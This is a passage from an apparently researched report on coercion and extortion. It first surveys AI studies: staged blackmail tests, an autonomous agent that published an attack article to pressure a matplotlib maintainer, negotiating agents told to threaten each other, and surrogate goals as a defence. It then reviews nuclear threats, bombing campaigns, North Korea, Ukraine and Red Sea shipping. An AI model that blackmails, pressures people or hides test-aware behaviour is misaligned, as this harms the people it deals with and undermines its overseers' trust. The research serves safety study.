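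Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of this work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Some of this improvement may not extend to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Some other developers' models still blackmailed at high rates in 2026, and a few lines of instructions could greatly change how often some models did so.

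*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at coercion outside a laboratory. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code written by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him to pressure him into changing his mind. It could not have added the code without the maintainer's consent, but it needed no control over the project to publish the article.

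Lynch and colleagues also warn against comparing models by how often they misbehave in staged tests. Researchers search for scenarios that produce bad behavior and often tailor them to particular models, so a model may have a low rate only because nobody has found the right scenario. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, even when its output doesn't mention the test.

### How AI models respond to threats

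If AI agents bargain with each other, it matters whether they give in to threats as well as whether they make them. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told some AI agents to coerce others and gave them ways to impose real consequences within the simulation. In one experiment, two agents negotiated a meeting time for the people they represented. Agents that negotiated fairly got their preferred time in 2.7 percent of runs. Those told to use coercion got it in 53.5 percent, but another 44.7 percent of their negotiations ended without a meeting.

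The researchers scored a preferred time as 1, an acceptable compromise as 0.5, and an undesirable time or no meeting as 0. With failures included, an agent that gave up a guaranteed compromise to try coercion would have gained only about 0.04 on average. Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the coercing agent then rejected. These negotiations were shorter than the others in the study, so more time to talk might have produced more agreements.

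In other experiments, one agent asked another to approve a request that the second agent had good reason to reject. Telling the first agent to use coercion raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points. When the reviewing agents rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80 percent of the time and usually wrote that it had no bearing on their decision. When they approved a request, they never gave the threat as a reason. The coercing agents nearly always made arguments as well, so the arguments may have persuaded the reviewers. The arguments may also have let the reviewers yield to the threat without admitting it.

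In the approval experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run when told to use coercion, while the Claude models almost never did. Smith and colleagues found little connection between how often a model made threats and how often it won approval. A model's tendency to threaten may therefore depend more on its training than on whether threats work.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested models on 101 scenarios involving threats and encountered two opposite problems. Some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspended an advertising campaign. If a model yields to such threats, an extorter needs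 little or no ability to do damage.

The researchers suspect that models learn to yield to pointless threats from human writing, in which people rarely threaten something the target doesn't mind. They rewrote the instructions to stop the models from yielding this way and to make their responses more varied. How often these models gave in therefore doesn't show how often AI agents in general would give in to extortion.

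Oesterheld and colleagues tested a way to make failed threats less harmful. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent gives her something. Bob could instruct the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob would lose nothing if she carried out the threat. The researchers call the agent's added concern a surrogate goal.

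For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. Simply describing the goal in the agent's instructions did not work well. A three-step method worked better. The model first checked whether it faced a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Training a model on examples worked about equally well, although the researchers tried this only on GPT-3.5, an old model, in 2024.

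Surrogate goals protect Bob from the damage, but Alice can still make demands of him. She collects as often as before and spends the same amount when she fails, so making threats would be just as profitable.

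## The record of nuclear threats and bombing

Since 1945 a few governments have been able to destroy countries they could not hope to occupy. If threats of destruction work well, these governments should have won large concessions. Political scientists have looked for such concessions by comparing hundreds of crises and threats, and by examining the few occasions when a government threatened to use nuclear weapons.

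### Counting threats and crises

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) uses a list of 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Some demands came from several states at once, so the list contains 242 challenger-target pairs. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

| Share of threats that succeeded | Nuclear challenger | Comparison group |
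|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% (nonnuclear challengers) |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Model estimate, other factors equal | 29% | 41% (nonnuclear challengers) |
| Model estimate, nonnuclear targets only | 24% | 40% (nonnuclear challengers) |

When the model includes factors such as conventional strength, the stakes and past conflict between the two states, the overall difference between nuclear and nonnuclear challengers could easily be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore conclude that nuclear weapons don't help challengers, rather than that they hurt them.

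Their explanation is that nuclear weapons can destroy but not take. States usually demand something like a town, a canal or the release of hostages, which a nuclear weapon cannot seize. It can only punish a refusal. Carrying out the threat would bring the challenger sanctions and new enemies, and its own survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts the threat. Alice has the same problem with her button, but a nuclear attack would harm the attacker far more than $500 harms Alice.

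Other researchers found that nuclear weapons help states win crises. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against nonnuclear opponents, and that these crises tended to be shorter than those between two nonnuclear states. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents won more often, including when both sides had nuclear weapons. He argues that the better-armed state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can take a greater risk of starting one.

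### Why the studies disagree

Studies by Beardsley and Asal and by Kroenig relied on a database of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85 percent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo in American planes and rescued hostages from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the rescue. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had threatened the other.

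The definition of success matters as much as the choice of cases. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a victory for the United States, because its coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Their definition is better for judging whether extortion works, because it excludes gains won by fighting.

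Kroenig criticized their data in a 2013 online debate. In some versions of their analysis, both nuclear weapons and conventional strength seemed to make a state's threats less likely to succeed. Kroenig found this so implausible that he concluded the data had to be biased toward weak states. But weak states may be more careful to make threats only when they have a good chance of success.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested whether strong states choose harder cases, and found that nuclear states chose easier ones. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. A model that also estimated how likely states were to make threats gave much the same result.

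Success rates don't measure how much a successful threat gained. Suppose one state demands a tenth of a neighbor's land, a stronger state demands half, and each succeeds a third of the time. Their success rates are equal, but the stronger state gains five times as much. If nuclear states use their advantage to ask for more, a comparison of success rates could miss that advantage completely.

*Survivability Not Superiority* reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that his result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley raised two objections that apply beyond the book. Ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear states may differ from others in ways that affect their threats. Researchers also have to decide which side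 was the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, that could be the Soviet Union, which put missiles in Cuba, or the United States, which demanded their removal.

Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that conflicting results are unsurprising because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way. An average over such different cases depends on which cases are included.

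### Ten nuclear threats

Most of the threats and crises in these studies had little to do with nuclear weapons. When the United States threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, nobody expected it to use them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, in words or actions, to use a nuclear weapon if the other side refused. They found such threats in only 12 percent of the relevant cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, 17 percent in Kroenig's and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's. The three studies therefore mostly test whether owning nuclear weapons helps a state in ordinary disputes.

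Downes and Glaser found ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and judged that three had plausibly succeeded.

| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | They left, but because of American economic pressure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
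| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success, with concessions by both sides |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
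| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Egypt complied, but very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–2002 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over 20 suspects | Superficial concessions that did not last |

Several of these nuclear threats were barely threats. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to make peace. He wanted the Soviets to see the alert without the American public noticing, so it was too limited to be convincing. Nobody had clearly told the Soviets that it was about Vietnam, so they had to guess what he wanted them to do.

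The Soviet threats over Berlin were clearer but not very credible. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, set deadlines and then extended or dropped them, and American officials concluded they could stand firm.

Even the successful threats gained little. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, killing about thirty soldiers. China then refused to resume border talks, even after Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a real attack. When the news leaked, Chinese leaders feared that an attack was imminent and agreed to negotiate, but they conceded nothing in the talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann count even this case as a failure in their main analysis, because China agreed only after some fighting.

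In 1962 President Kennedy got the Soviet Union to remove the missiles it had only just placed in Cuba. In return he publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he learned that American forces had gone to their second-highest level of alert. According to Downes and Glaser, he did so because he feared that the United States would invade Cuba and that the fighting would turn nuclear.

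Japan's surrender was a far larger concession. It came closest to the exception Schelling allowed, in which a country threatened with disaster hands over something that could be seized only with heavy losses. After an atomic bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima, President Truman threatened more attacks unless Japan accepted the Allied terms. Japan surrendered nine days later, and American troops occupied the country without having to invade it.

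Japan was already losing the war when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it could not retaliate against American cities. The Soviet Union also invaded Japanese-held Manchuria three days after the Hiroshima bombing, and historians still dispute whether the atomic bombings or the invasion did more to bring about Japan's surrender. Even after both, the Japanese cabinet remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened.

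Downes and Glaser help explain why such success is rare by distinguishing threats that a government expects from those it doesn't. A government that expects a nuclear threat can stay out of the dispute or give way early. One that stays in has usually decided that the issue is worth the risk, so it is hard to frighten when the threat comes. Japan had no chance to make that choice because its leaders didn't know that the bomb existed. Khrushchev had expected to finish installing his missiles before the Americans found them. A new means of destruction may therefore win the most concessions when it first appears, before potential victims have had time to plan for it.

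### Concessions without a threat

A count of crises leaves out cases where a weak state gives way before anyone threatens it. The most effective nuclear powers might therefore seem to gain nothing from their weapons, because they never have to threaten anyone.

Downes and Glaser doubt that states have often made concessions to avoid a nuclear threat before anyone made one. No state expects a nuclear threat over something minor, so these concessions would have to be large, and historians would notice them. A potential victim also has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the victim can usually still give in. Other scholars have argued that merely acquiring nuclear weapons wins concessions, but three of their four examples involve concessions from allies. The fourth is the American decision to recognize communist China, for which the United States had other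 reasons, such as isolating the Soviet Union.

These arguments are less convincing for small concessions that add up. Finland turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947 to avoid offending the Soviet Union, and for decades afterwards it was careful about what it said and which organizations it joined. Its case shows that a state can give up a good deal without appearing in a list of threats, though nuclear weapons were not the cause, since the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949 and could have invaded.

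### Bombing civilians

Bombing provides more cases in which states carried out the destruction. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. His *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) restates the main finding that punishing civilians rarely if ever makes a government give in. Bombing works better as denial, when it convinces the enemy that its army cannot take or hold what it is fighting for.

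American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam's support for the insurgency in the South. A similar campaign in 1972 helped persuade the North to negotiate, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape attributes the different results to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which needed massed troops and supplies that aircraft could hit.

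Kosovo is the case that best supports coercion by punishment. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia, killing about 500 civilians, and Serbia gave up control of the province. Pape thinks Serbia's leader feared a ground invasion, which NATO was visibly preparing, more than the bombing.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work*, statistically analyzed attempts to coerce with air power from 1917 to 1999. These attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

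War on the Rocks reports that scholars often considered Pape's categories of bombing too mechanistic. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critique that borrows the title of Pape's book, points out that the Allies bombed Germany's war industry as well as its cities, but denial still did not make Germany give in, and the Allies had to conquer it.

A list of bombing campaigns also leaves out threats that worked before any bombs fell. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president signed his country over to Germany that night. German troops were already crossing the border, though, so the threat of conquest may have been enough by itself.

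A campaign of punishment also tests something different from a threat, because by the time the bombing starts, the victim has already refused the demand once and may have decided that it can bear the damage. The evidence is therefore better at showing that conventional bombing seldom breaks a determined government than at showing how many governments would make concessions to avoid it.

Denial does not win concessions cheaply either. Pape writes that successful coercion usually takes almost as long and costs almost as much as fighting to the end. A state that coerces by denial needs an army nearly good enough to win outright.

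Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons. They can do so much damage that even a small chance of their use puts pressure on a state. But both sides feel that pressure, so he expects nuclear coercion to be rare and to end most often in a return to the status quo, which would give an extorter nothing.

### Why the strong meet refusal

States usually threaten much weaker opponents, and the threats still often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that targets resist because, if they give in, the challenger and others may conclude that they will give in again. A challenger could make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. But powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

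Bob should pay a single $1,000 demand only if the chance that Alice will press her button is above 10 percent. If he expects that paying will bring four more demands of the same size, and that he will pay those too, the chance must be above 50 percent.

Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered about twice as much land farther north in exchange. The Finns refused because they feared that conceding would leave them less able to resist the next demand. The Soviet Union invaded and took about a tenth of the country, but an enormous number of Soviet soldiers died. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted similar demands for bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

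If this explanation is right, targets should yield more readily to a challenger that cannot return with further demands. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) found support for this in data on compellent threats. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* describes the same difficulty as a problem of trust, in which greater power makes a challenger's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. A survey experiment that asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China supported this account.

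An extorter that can destroy but not conquer has an advantage, because its victim need not fear, as the Finns did, that a first concession will open the way to an invasion. But the victim still has to fear another demand, because conceding does not remove the weapon.

### North Korea

North Korea comes closer than any other state to being an agent that can destroy what it cannot take. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy is about a sixtieth the size of the South's. The North's army has little prospect of conquering the South against American and South Korean forces. But about half of South Koreans live in or around Seoul, much of which is within range of North Korean artillery, and North Korea has had nuclear weapons since the 2000s.

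In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it removed fuel from a reactor at Yongbyon that could have supplied plutonium for several bombs. The United States considered bombing the site. American commanders estimated that a war could cause more than half a million military casualties in its first ninety days, most of them South Korean. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments reached a deal called the Agreed Framework that October.

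North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program. In return it would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The United States also promised to move toward normal relations.

The artillery threatening Seoul helped deter an attack on Yongbyon, but North Korea received nothing in this bargain simply for refraining from shelling the city. It received concessions for halting its weapons program. This resembles extortion, since the United States made concessions to stop something it would rather North Korea had never started.

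The payments were also modest. The fuel arrived until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. The reactors were never finished. The Congressional Research Service puts American aid from 1995 to 2008 at a little over $1.3 billion, or about $93 million a year. More than half of it was food, much of it in response to a famine. South Korea gave more, partly because its presidents at the time wanted reconciliation. North Korea spends billions of dollars a year on its armed forces, so the American payments covered only a small fraction of what its weapons cost. But it would presumably have kept a large army anyway, so the aid cost it little extra and was still worth having.

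After its first nuclear test in 2006, North Korea obtained more fuel, the return of about $25 million in frozen bank deposits and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States put it back on the list in 2017. In 2012 the United States promised 240,000 tons of food but did not deliver it, because North Korea launched a rocket within weeks. In 2018 President Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea after meeting Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader. At their next summit, in Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. Trump refused, and the talks ended without a deal.

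North Korea has also used force without demanding anything. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later that year North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. The danger to Seoul was one reason the South did not respond with a larger attack. But the South cut off most trade with the North after the sinking, so deterring a larger attack did not bring North Korea income.

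North Korea's larger gains have come from other sources. From 2023 it sold Russia large quantities of shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it sent troops. The FBI holds it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is more than all American aid to the country from 1995 to 2008.

North Korea's nuclear weapons have most reliably served to keep its government in power. Downes and Glaser classify its nuclear threats of 2013, 2016 and 2017 as deterrent, and none of the ten compellent threats on their list is North Korean. Cebul notes that decades of American demands have not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear program. Part of the difficulty is assuring its government that it would be safe if it disarmed. North Korean officials have often pointed to Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons program in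 2003 and died in 2011 in an uprising that NATO supported from the air.

### Nuclear weapons as a shield

A state may benefit from the power to destroy even if no other state concedes anything to it. If other states are afraid to fight it, it can attack a neighbor with conventional forces at less risk. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that the opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence during crises from 1945 to 2000. Even an aggressor can use this deterrent effect to keep what it has taken.

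Pape observes that some disputes between nuclear powers have ended with new boundaries after one side quickly seized territory. His example is Crimea, which Russia took from Ukraine in 2014 before anyone could organize a defense. Russia's nuclear weapons could not have taken the peninsula, but they made it more dangerous for any outside power to help Ukraine retake it.

Nuclear weapons have often protected their owners less well than this. In 1999, a year after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, its troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to retake them without sending its forces across the line. Pakistan's weapons may have helped to keep the war small, but Pakistan lost the ground. Nor did they prevent India from striking air bases deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir.

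Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the largest attempt so far to use nuclear threats to keep other countries from intervening against an invasion. On the first day, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but no combat troops, and refused to impose a no-fly zone. President Biden repeatedly explained that he wanted to avoid a third world war. NATO countries might have stayed out even without Putin's warnings, because Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads.

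The threats also seem to have slowed the supply of weapons. Western governments hesitated over long-range rockets, modern tanks, fighter jets and strikes inside Russia. They eventually allowed all of these, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Worries about costs, training and their own stocks also caused delays, so it is hard to tell how much Russia gained from the threats alone. But even a delay of several months can help an army hold captured ground.

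Russia got much less when it tried to make others give something up. Shortly before the war it demanded that NATO stop expanding and withdraw forces from eastern Europe, but Finland joined the alliance in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. In September 2022 Putin declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be part of Russia, promised to defend Russian territory by every available means, and said this was not a bluff. Six weeks later Russian troops withdrew from Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and Ukraine retook it. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's own Kursk region and held part of it for months.

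The danger may still have been real. Downes and Glaser write that American officials considered nuclear use more likely once the invasion had stalled, though not necessarily probable, because so much was at stake for Putin. The officials feared a limited strike to improve Russia's bargaining position, not an all-out war.

Russia's army had to fight for the land that Russia holds in Ukraine. Russia's nuclear weapons won no concessions themselves, but they made the conquest easier by keeping NATO's forces out. The capacity for cheap destruction can therefore help an aggressor even when extortion fails, provided that its army can still take ground from the victim.

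## Current wars: costly conquest and cheap bombardment

Russia is fighting to take ground in Ukraine while also using drones and missiles to bombard cities hundreds of kilometers beyond the front. The Houthis of Yemen, and later Iran, have attacked merchant ships on routes that neither could hold against the American navy.

### Taking ground in Ukraine

According to Escobar's *Brute Force and Coercion in Ukraine*, Russia made most of its gains in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and that autumn Ukraine retook more than 3,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in days. Once both armies had dug in, attackers on either side suffered far heavier losses. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 gained only a few hundred square kilometers.

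The area figures in this table come from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, and the loss figures come from Ukraine's General Staff.

| Period | Net Russian gain (km²) | Russians killed or wounded | Losses per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 4,170 | About 431,000 | 103 |
| 2025 | About 4,830 | About 418,000 | 87 |
| October 2026 | A small net loss | More than 54,000 | – |
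| November 2026 | Less than 20 | 68,104 | More than 3,400 |

At the pace of 2025, Russia would have needed about a century to take the rest of Ukraine. October 2026 was the second month in a row in which it lost more ground than it took (Cole 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). In November Russian troops seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometers, but Ukrainian advances elsewhere offset nearly all of that (Smart and Pfarrer 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, instead counts a net Ukrainian gain of 88 square kilometers for the month.

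A Western assessment described in i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) agrees with Ukraine's figure for Russian losses that month and projects 500,000 for the year. Ukraine has a reason to exaggerate these losses, but even if the true number for November were half as large, Russia would have lost more than 1,700 soldiers for each square kilometer it gained that month.

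Small drones are a large part of the reason. A pilot watching through the camera of a drone that costs about $500 flies it into a vehicle or a soldier. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British research institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Most drones miss or malfunction, but even if four out of five fail, each hit takes about $2,500 worth of drones, while a tank costs millions.

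Drones watch a strip many kilometers deep on both sides of the front, so vehicles can no longer gather for a breakthrough. Mines and artillery also do much to stop attacks. Russia turned instead to sending a few soldiers at a time to slip between Ukrainian positions. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, thinks this method is failing too, because Ukraine has become better at finding the infiltrators and Russia has fewer men to send (quoted in *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

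Cheap destruction helps make conquest expensive here. Drones help the defender more than the attacker because an advancing soldier is easier to find and kill than one who stays under cover. Unlike nuclear weapons, drones stop an attack whether or not the attacker believes a threat.

### Bombing behind the front

By Ukraine's count, Russia launched about 54,000 long-range drones in 2025, many of them decoys, and nearly 2,000 missiles. The rate has since risen. President Zelenskyy counted about 1,960 drones in one week in late November 2026, almost twice the weekly average for 2025. Russia's main attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds for an estimated $20,000 to $70,000 each. Even at the higher price, all the drones launched in 2025 would have cost less than $4 billion, out of a Russian military budget of about $150 billion.

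Ukraine shot down or jammed more than 80 percent of these drones in 2025, which made destruction more expensive for Russia. If a drone costs $35,000 and one in five gets through, Russia spends $175,000 for each one that does. If only one in twenty got through, it would spend $700,000. But a drone that reaches a power plant can still do far more than $700,000 in damage.

Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for them fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, after Russia apparently changed how the missiles maneuver as they approach. The cost of an interception also depends heavily on the defensive weapon. The prices here are rough public estimates.

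| Interceptor | Cost | Incoming weapon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | Shahed-type drone | $20,000–70,000 |
| Patriot missile (PAC-3 MSE) | About $4 million | Iskander ballistic missile | $2–3 million |
| American naval missile (SM-2) | About $2 million | Simple Houthi drone | A few thousand dollars |

The interceptor drone in the first row costs a fraction of what it destroys, even if it takes several attempts. People often cite comparisons like the one in the last row as proof that defense cannot last, but the price of the incoming weapon is the wrong comparison when the interceptor saves something far more valuable. A $4 million missile is well worth its price if it protects a generating plant in winter.

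Ukraine's more serious problem with Patriots is a shortage of interceptors. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors to all its customers in 2025. Crews often fire two at each target, so a year's output would stop about 310 missiles. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in 2025 that Russia was making 60 to 70 Iskander missiles a month.

Russia's bombing has done great harm in Ukraine. The United Nations confirmed that the war killed 2,514 civilians there in 2025, more than in either of the two previous years, though many of them died near the front. In the spring of 2024, Russian strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of Ukraine's peak winter demand. One attack in January 2026 left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, roughly half the total, without heat. In early December 2026, strikes on the bridges over the Dnipro cut transport between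 the two halves of Kyiv for hours. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports three daytime attacks in a row as Russia intensified its campaign.

Ukraine strikes back at long range. In 2022 Escobar expected it to avoid attacks meant to cause pain inside Russia, because they could have led Western governments to withhold weapons. Ukraine has since built its own long-range drones and aims many of them at oil refineries, which supply both the army and the public. Reuters calculated that strikes in August 2025 shut down about 17 percent of Russia's refining capacity, and Russia restricted gasoline exports. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten warplanes.

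### What the bombing has won

Escobar applied Schelling's distinction between brute force and the power to hurt to the first year of the war in Ukraine. When the Ukrainian army advanced near Kharkiv in 2022, Russia attacked power and water supplies. The attacks could not stop the advance, so Escobar interpreted them as an attempt to convince Ukrainians that resistance was not worth the pain, but the Ukrainians kept fighting.

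Ukraine has nevertheless made concessions since 2022. The last column of the table is a judgment about which pressure mattered most, based mainly on timing.

| Date | What Ukraine offered or gave | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Neutrality, in return for security guarantees | Russian troops outside Kyiv |
| March 2025 | An unconditional 30-day ceasefire | The United States had suspended military aid and intelligence |
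| April 2025 | A share for the United States in future mineral revenue | The need to keep American support |
| December 2025 | Giving up its bid to join NATO, in return for security guarantees | An American peace plan and slow losses of ground |

Bombing probably made Ukraine more eager for a ceasefire. It also used up air-defense missiles that only allies could replace, and this made American pressure more effective. But the offers of 2025 followed American decisions much more closely than they followed Russian air raids. The United States got its way by withholding help, as the extorters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma do, and did not need to threaten destruction.

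Russia's central territorial demand in these talks was the part of the Donetsk region it had failed to capture, including a belt of fortified cities. In January 2026, when much of Kyiv had no heat, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians about giving up all of the Donbas in exchange for security guarantees. A little over half rejected the idea outright, and about 40 percent would have accepted it. In November 2026 Ukrainian troops still held the fortified cities.

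The clearest direct result of the bombing has been short agreements to pause it. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine agreed to stop attacking each other's energy facilities for 30 days, though each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. Russia had its own refineries to protect, so this was closer to mutual restraint between two sides that could hit each other than to Ukraine giving in to extortion. In January 2026 President Trump said that Putin had agreed to spare Kyiv for a week during a cold spell, but heavy strikes resumed within days.

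This fits Pape's finding that punishing civilians rarely makes a government give in. Ukrainians also have reason to doubt that a concession would permanently stop the drone attacks, because Russia would still have the factories that make the drones.

### The Red Sea

In November 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea and demanded that Israel end its war in Gaza. Over the next two years they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones, explosive boats and anti-ship missiles, sinking four and killing at least nine sailors.

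The American navy shot down many of the weapons. By January 2025 it had fired about 120 SM-2 missiles (roughly $2 million each) and 80 SM-6 missiles (roughly $4 million each). These two types alone cost about $560 million.

Most large shipping companies stopped using the Red Sea route anyway. Suez Canal transits fell from about 26,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2024. Sailing around Africa adds ten days or more to a voyage between Asia and Europe and about $1 million in fuel to a round trip. For ships that stayed, war-risk insurance rose from less than 0.1 percent of the ship's value to as much as 1 percent, or $1 million per passage for a $100 million ship. Egypt's canal revenue fell from about $10 billion to $4 billion, although the Houthis had no quarrel with Egypt and received none of the lost money.

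The Houthis may have found a way to collect money from shipowners. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that, according to its sources, they were earning about $180 million a month by selling safe passage, though it could not verify the figure. If it is right, the fees came to more than $2 billion a year, an enormous sum in one of the world's poorest countries. But the route around Africa limits what the Houthis can charge, because no shipowner would pay more for safe passage than the detour costs.

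The Houthis had much less success with their political demand. Israel did not change its policy in Gaza to protect shipping, even though its port at Eilat lost nearly all its business. The Houthis paused their attacks when ceasefires in Gaza began in January and October 2025, but Israel and Hamas negotiated those ceasefires with heavy American involvement. When a demand is met for some other reason, the side making the threat can stop without losing face, which makes such threats look more successful than they were.

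The United States and Britain began bombing the Houthis in January 2024. From March to May 2025 the United States ran a much larger campaign, which cost more than $1 billion in seven weeks. It ended when Oman brokered a deal in which the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone and the United States stopped bombing. The deal did not cover Israel, and in July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships. The United States, the strongest of the Houthis' targets, had thus protected its own ships but left others exposed. The Houthis kept their weapons, and they resumed attacks on Israel in March 2026 and on Saudi Arabia that July.

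### The Strait of Hormuz

Before 2026 about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran had long threatened to close the strait if attacked. Before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, American commanders warned President Trump that Iran might do so. He expected Iran to give in first, and thought the American military could reopen the strait if Iran did close it. The threat did not deter the attack, and Iran closed the strait.

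Iran used speedboats, drones, missiles and mines against shipping, and the rising cost of insurance also did much to keep ships away. War-risk premiums had already risen from 0.125 percent of a ship's value to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent in the days before the war, and by March 9 they had risen another four- to sixfold. Escorting ships was possible but slow. By one estimate, seven or eight destroyers could protect three or four merchant ships a day, whereas about 138 ships a day had used the strait before the war.

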